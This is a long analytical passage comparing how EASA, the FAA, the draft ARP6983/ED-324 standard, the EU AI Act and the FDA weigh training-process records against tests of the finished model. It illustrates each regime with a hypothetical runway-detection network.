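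Poisoning, where someone plants harmful examples in the training data, matters for safety because tests on ordinary images might never reveal a hidden trigger. Records of who collected, labelled and altered each image reduce the opportunities for tampering, and hashes taken on the day of collection expose later changes. Neither can show that the labellers were honest, and guarantees computed from the training data don't yet scale to networks like Xwing's. Xwing's records would also omit the data used to train the public weights it started from.

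### What EASA asks for

The European regulator considers training records important to certification. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a machine-learning model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" that produced it.

Taken literally, this is wrong for a frozen model, whose output no longer depends on its training history. But it is reasonable as a statement about evidence, since that history is one of the few guides to how the model will behave on images nobody has tried. Durand and colleagues rely on the first point and EASA on the second, and the two are compatible.

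Despite the name, EASA's definition of learning assurance covers the product as well as the learning process. The full definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, treats correcting errors in that process as the means of producing a component that meets its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalises sufficiently and is robust.

The working method is the W-shaped process. Conventional aviation engineering follows a V, with requirements and design on the way down and testing on the way up. For a learned component, engineers insert another V for the data and the training. *CoDANN II* (2021), which EASA wrote with Daedalean, a company developing a camera-based landing aid, describes the main steps. The right-hand column applies them to a runway detector.

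| Step | Work on a runway detector |
|---|---|
| Requirements for the learned component | State the distances, angles and weather in which it must find the runway |
| Data management | Collect and label images, and divide them into training, validation and test sets |
| Learning process management | Choose the architecture, the hyperparameters and the rule for stopping |
| Model training | Fit the weights |
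| Learning process verification | Measure the trained model on images kept out of training |
| Model implementation | Convert the trained model into the inference model |
| Inference model verification and integration | Test the inference model on the aircraft's computer |
| Independent data and learning verification | Have someone other than the developers check the datasets and the training |
| Requirements verification | Compare the results with the original requirements |

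The first V ends with a trained model, and the second starts by implementing it. In the industry's version of the W, the first V passes a model description to the second. According to Valot and colleagues, this description leaves out the learning rate and the loss function (the formula that measures errors in training). It is very close to Durand and colleagues' instantiating artifacts. Durand and colleagues in effect propose that the authority start its work at the middle of the W, with a certification dataset.

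EASA's objectives specify what the applicant has to show at each stage. Those that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe come from the first two issues of its Concept Paper, the second from 2024. EASA wrote there that the objectives would serve as a basis for formal rules and were not definitive guidance.

The applicant has to define data quality requirements covering completeness, accuracy and correct labelling, then verify the datasets against them. EASA also expects evidence that the operational design domain has no safety gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into boxes and checking how much data falls into each box and how stable the model is there.

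This works well for two conditions. Ten intervals each for glide angle and distance give 100 boxes, and Xwing's 28,442 training images would average 284 per box. Six conditions give a million boxes, and the same images could cover fewer than 3% of them even if each landed in a different box. EASA notes, in slides on its research project about approving machine learning, that developers often do not address completeness and representativeness and that few tools exist for checking them.

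On generalisation, the applicant has to provide quantifiable bounds on how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on the data it learned from. This is the objective that might turn training data into a failure rate, so it is worth seeing what the textbook bound gives. If a training program could choose among M possible models, and n independent training examples come from the operational design domain, then with probability at least 1 − δ the failure rate on new inputs exceeds the failure rate in training by at most

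√( ln(M/δ) / 2n )

A network with a million 8-bit weights can take 256 to the power of 1,000,000 forms. With δ at 5%, and Xwing's 23,442 real training images treated as independent, the bound is 10.9. A failure rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative. For a single finished model tested on 3,488 images that played no part in its training, M is 1 and the bound is about 0.02, or 2 percentage points. To get the same bound from the training data alone, the applicant would need about 6.5 billion independent images. Sharper formulas exist, but an applicant will usually do better by testing the finished model on fresh data, which is product evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the usual answer to this objective is a mix of extensive testing and theoretical analysis.

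EASA requires applicants to identify the training environment, but to qualify it only when they claim credit for it, for example by arguing that the training process reliably produces a safe model. It prefers applicants to rely on that environment as little as possible and to concentrate on the fixed inference model. Under a similar rule in its September paper, an AI-based tool that an aviation organisation uses may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output.

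Durand and colleagues could base their whole argument on that rule by treating the training program as a tool and the weights as its output. But the rule requires the output to be "fully" verified, and a certification dataset can't do that because it only samples the detector's behaviour.

For the inference model, the applicant has to document every transformation of the trained model and show that none degrades its behaviour. The applicant also has to measure performance on independent datasets that reflect operational conditions. Durand and colleagues would not object to either requirement.

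None of this is binding yet. EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 in November 2025, with a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Ryan reports that it covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and in September EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses.

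The third issue of the Concept Paper, which EASA (2026) released in draft in June, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. An uncrewed cargo aircraft like Xwing's would probably fall in that last group, which the 2024 issue left out.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft's opening chapters, describes two provisions that would matter to such an applicant, both concerned with evidence of performance rather than training. Systems could run in "shadow operations" to gather data from real flights before anyone relies on them. For example, a runway detector could record its output while pilots land. An applicant who can show that a system makes operations safer overall could also receive a reduction of one assurance level, except for catastrophic failures.

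### The draft industry standard

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a standard intended for both regulators, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The standard adopts learning assurance and the W-shaped development process. Its verification step covers the datasets and the descriptions of data processing as well as the trained model, so the applicant must also check the training set against requirements.

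The standard is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish it in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still described it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The first issue of the standard will cover only models that learn offline from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards, and only up to level C. If the hazard analysis gives a higher level, the applicant can't use it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and that EASA too will initially refuse learned components at those levels. Both regimes therefore rule out using process evidence for the failures that testing can't cover, which were the best reason for wanting it. Regulators evidently don't trust training records to support a claimed failure rate of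 1 in a billion.

Whether the runway detector would qualify is uncertain. A missed runway is level C, but wrong corners could cause an erroneous latitude, which is level B. Xwing would have to show that the conventional monitoring around the detector prevents this. EASA allows no reduction merely because the learned component is part of a larger system.

The first issue also does not cover poisoning, because the committee excluded information security. EUROCAE lists a separate report on that subject, which is also still a draft.

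### What the FAA asks for

The committee would probably dispute the FAA's complaint that the draft standard emphasizes process over the deployed artifact. The committee's slides describe the standard as performance-based, on the grounds that safety in machine learning is a matter of performance at set thresholds.

The FAA lists six characteristics on which it wants evidence about the deployed system. The last column gives possible evidence for a runway detector.

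| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement between the output and the expected output in the modelling data | Distance between predicted and labelled corners |
| Behaviour | Output inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Responses to listed runways, and to motorways or closed runways |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | Estimated failure probability in service |
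| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | A 95% limit on that probability |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes | Robustness certificates, or tests with added noise |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs by the modelling data | Comparison of the development images with the operational design domain |

Most of the list supports Durand and colleagues' position, because an evaluator with the executable and a good dataset can measure expected error, its confidence limit and at least some of the sensitivity. Testing for unintended behaviour, however, requires images from outside the domain, which a certification dataset designed to represent the domain would not contain.

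Even the FAA, which wants to judge the finished model, may expect to know what data the model was trained on. Its data completeness item concerns the modelling data, which the agency describes as defining the intended behaviour. For a learned model, the training data do that.

### The Collins case

The only approved example that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe in detail weakly supports the same conclusion. Collins Aerospace wanted to replace a slow calculation of the best cruising altitude with a compact neural network, the Recommended Cruise Level function. No existing guidance covered it, so Collins used an issue paper, the document in which the FAA and an applicant settle compliance questions case by case.

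Collins began with a white paper on the network that described its training in some detail, including how the company collected and curated the data and which tools and parameters it chose. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, which now applies to several of the agency's minimum standards for equipment. No assurance requirements were relaxed on the grounds that the network was only one part of a larger piece of software.

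This was about as favourable a case for product evidence alone as an applicant could find, yet the submission still described the training. The network is low-risk and replaces an existing algorithm. Engineers could presumably use that algorithm to compute the right answer for as many test inputs as they liked, which nobody can do for photographs of runways.

It isn't clear whether the FAA would have refused an application without that description, because Collins chose what to disclose in its white paper, and Bezzecchi and colleagues don't say which parts the agency relied on. The question matters less for a company that wants to sell in both the United States and Europe, since Bezzecchi and colleagues advise preparing for the stricter regulator on each point, and EASA is stricter on training data.

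### Schemes outside aviation

Researchers on software certification have proposed schemes for both situations, an authority that can see the training and one that can't.

Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine-Learning-Based Applications*, propose certifying a stated property, such as robustness, fairness or privacy, with evidence on the data, the training process and the model. For the robustness of a runway detector, evidence on the data might show that nobody tampered with the images, and evidence on the process might show that the developers trained on fogged and blurred copies, as Xwing did. Evidence on the model would be tests and proofs.

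The factors shouldn't count equally for every property. Excellent data can't make up for a detector that misses too many runways in testing, and mediocre data don't invalidate a pass on a large enough test with fresh images. For differential privacy, however, the training process is nearly all that matters. The scheme is most useful as a reminder to ask which factor a claim depends on.

Damiani and Ardagna (2020), in *Certified Machine-Learning Models*, assume that the authority has no access to the training. They would define the desired property through a suite of tests, monitor the model statistically while it is in use, and let the certificate change with the results. Theirs is the published position closest to that of Durand and colleagues, except that they would keep collecting evidence after approval.

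As an invented example for Xwing, suppose the authority suspended the certificate whenever the fleet missed three or more runways in a ten-week period of 4,000 approaches. A detector exactly at the ceiling of 1 miss in 10,000 approaches would trigger a suspension in about 0.8% of such periods, and one ten times worse would do so in 76%. This safeguard is useful and needs no training records, but it reveals a bad detector only after failures have happened. It therefore suits functions where another instrument or a pilot can cover for the detector, and no authority could use it for a failure that destroys the aircraft.

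### The AI Act and medical devices

European law outside aviation has the most extensive requirements for training data. The AI Act of 2024 requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also document where the data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it.

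Where an outside body assesses such a system, the Act gives it access to all three datasets as far as its task requires. It can access the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. This is nearly the reverse of Durand and colleagues' proposal, which puts the weights first and doesn't require the training data to be handed over. If the training data break the Act's requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again, even if the model scores well.

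These duties do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. They reach aviation indirectly, through the rules that EASA is writing in response to the Act.

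The US Food and Drug Administration relies more on recommendations for medical devices. In January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI, it asked manufacturers to describe their training and test data, including how they collected the data, whether the data represent the intended patients, and how they kept the two sets separate. Like the FAA, it wants evidence of how the finished product performs, but it also wants a description of the training data.

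Its treatment of updates is the part most relevant to Xwing. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan for approval with the device. The plan describes the expected changes, how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain and test each new version, and what could go wrong. A later version that stays within the plan and passes the tests doesn't need a new submission. An airline that added an airport every few months might want the same arrangement. To get it, the applicant would have to disclose the training process, which Durand and colleagues prefer to keep internal, and each new detector would still have to pass its tests.
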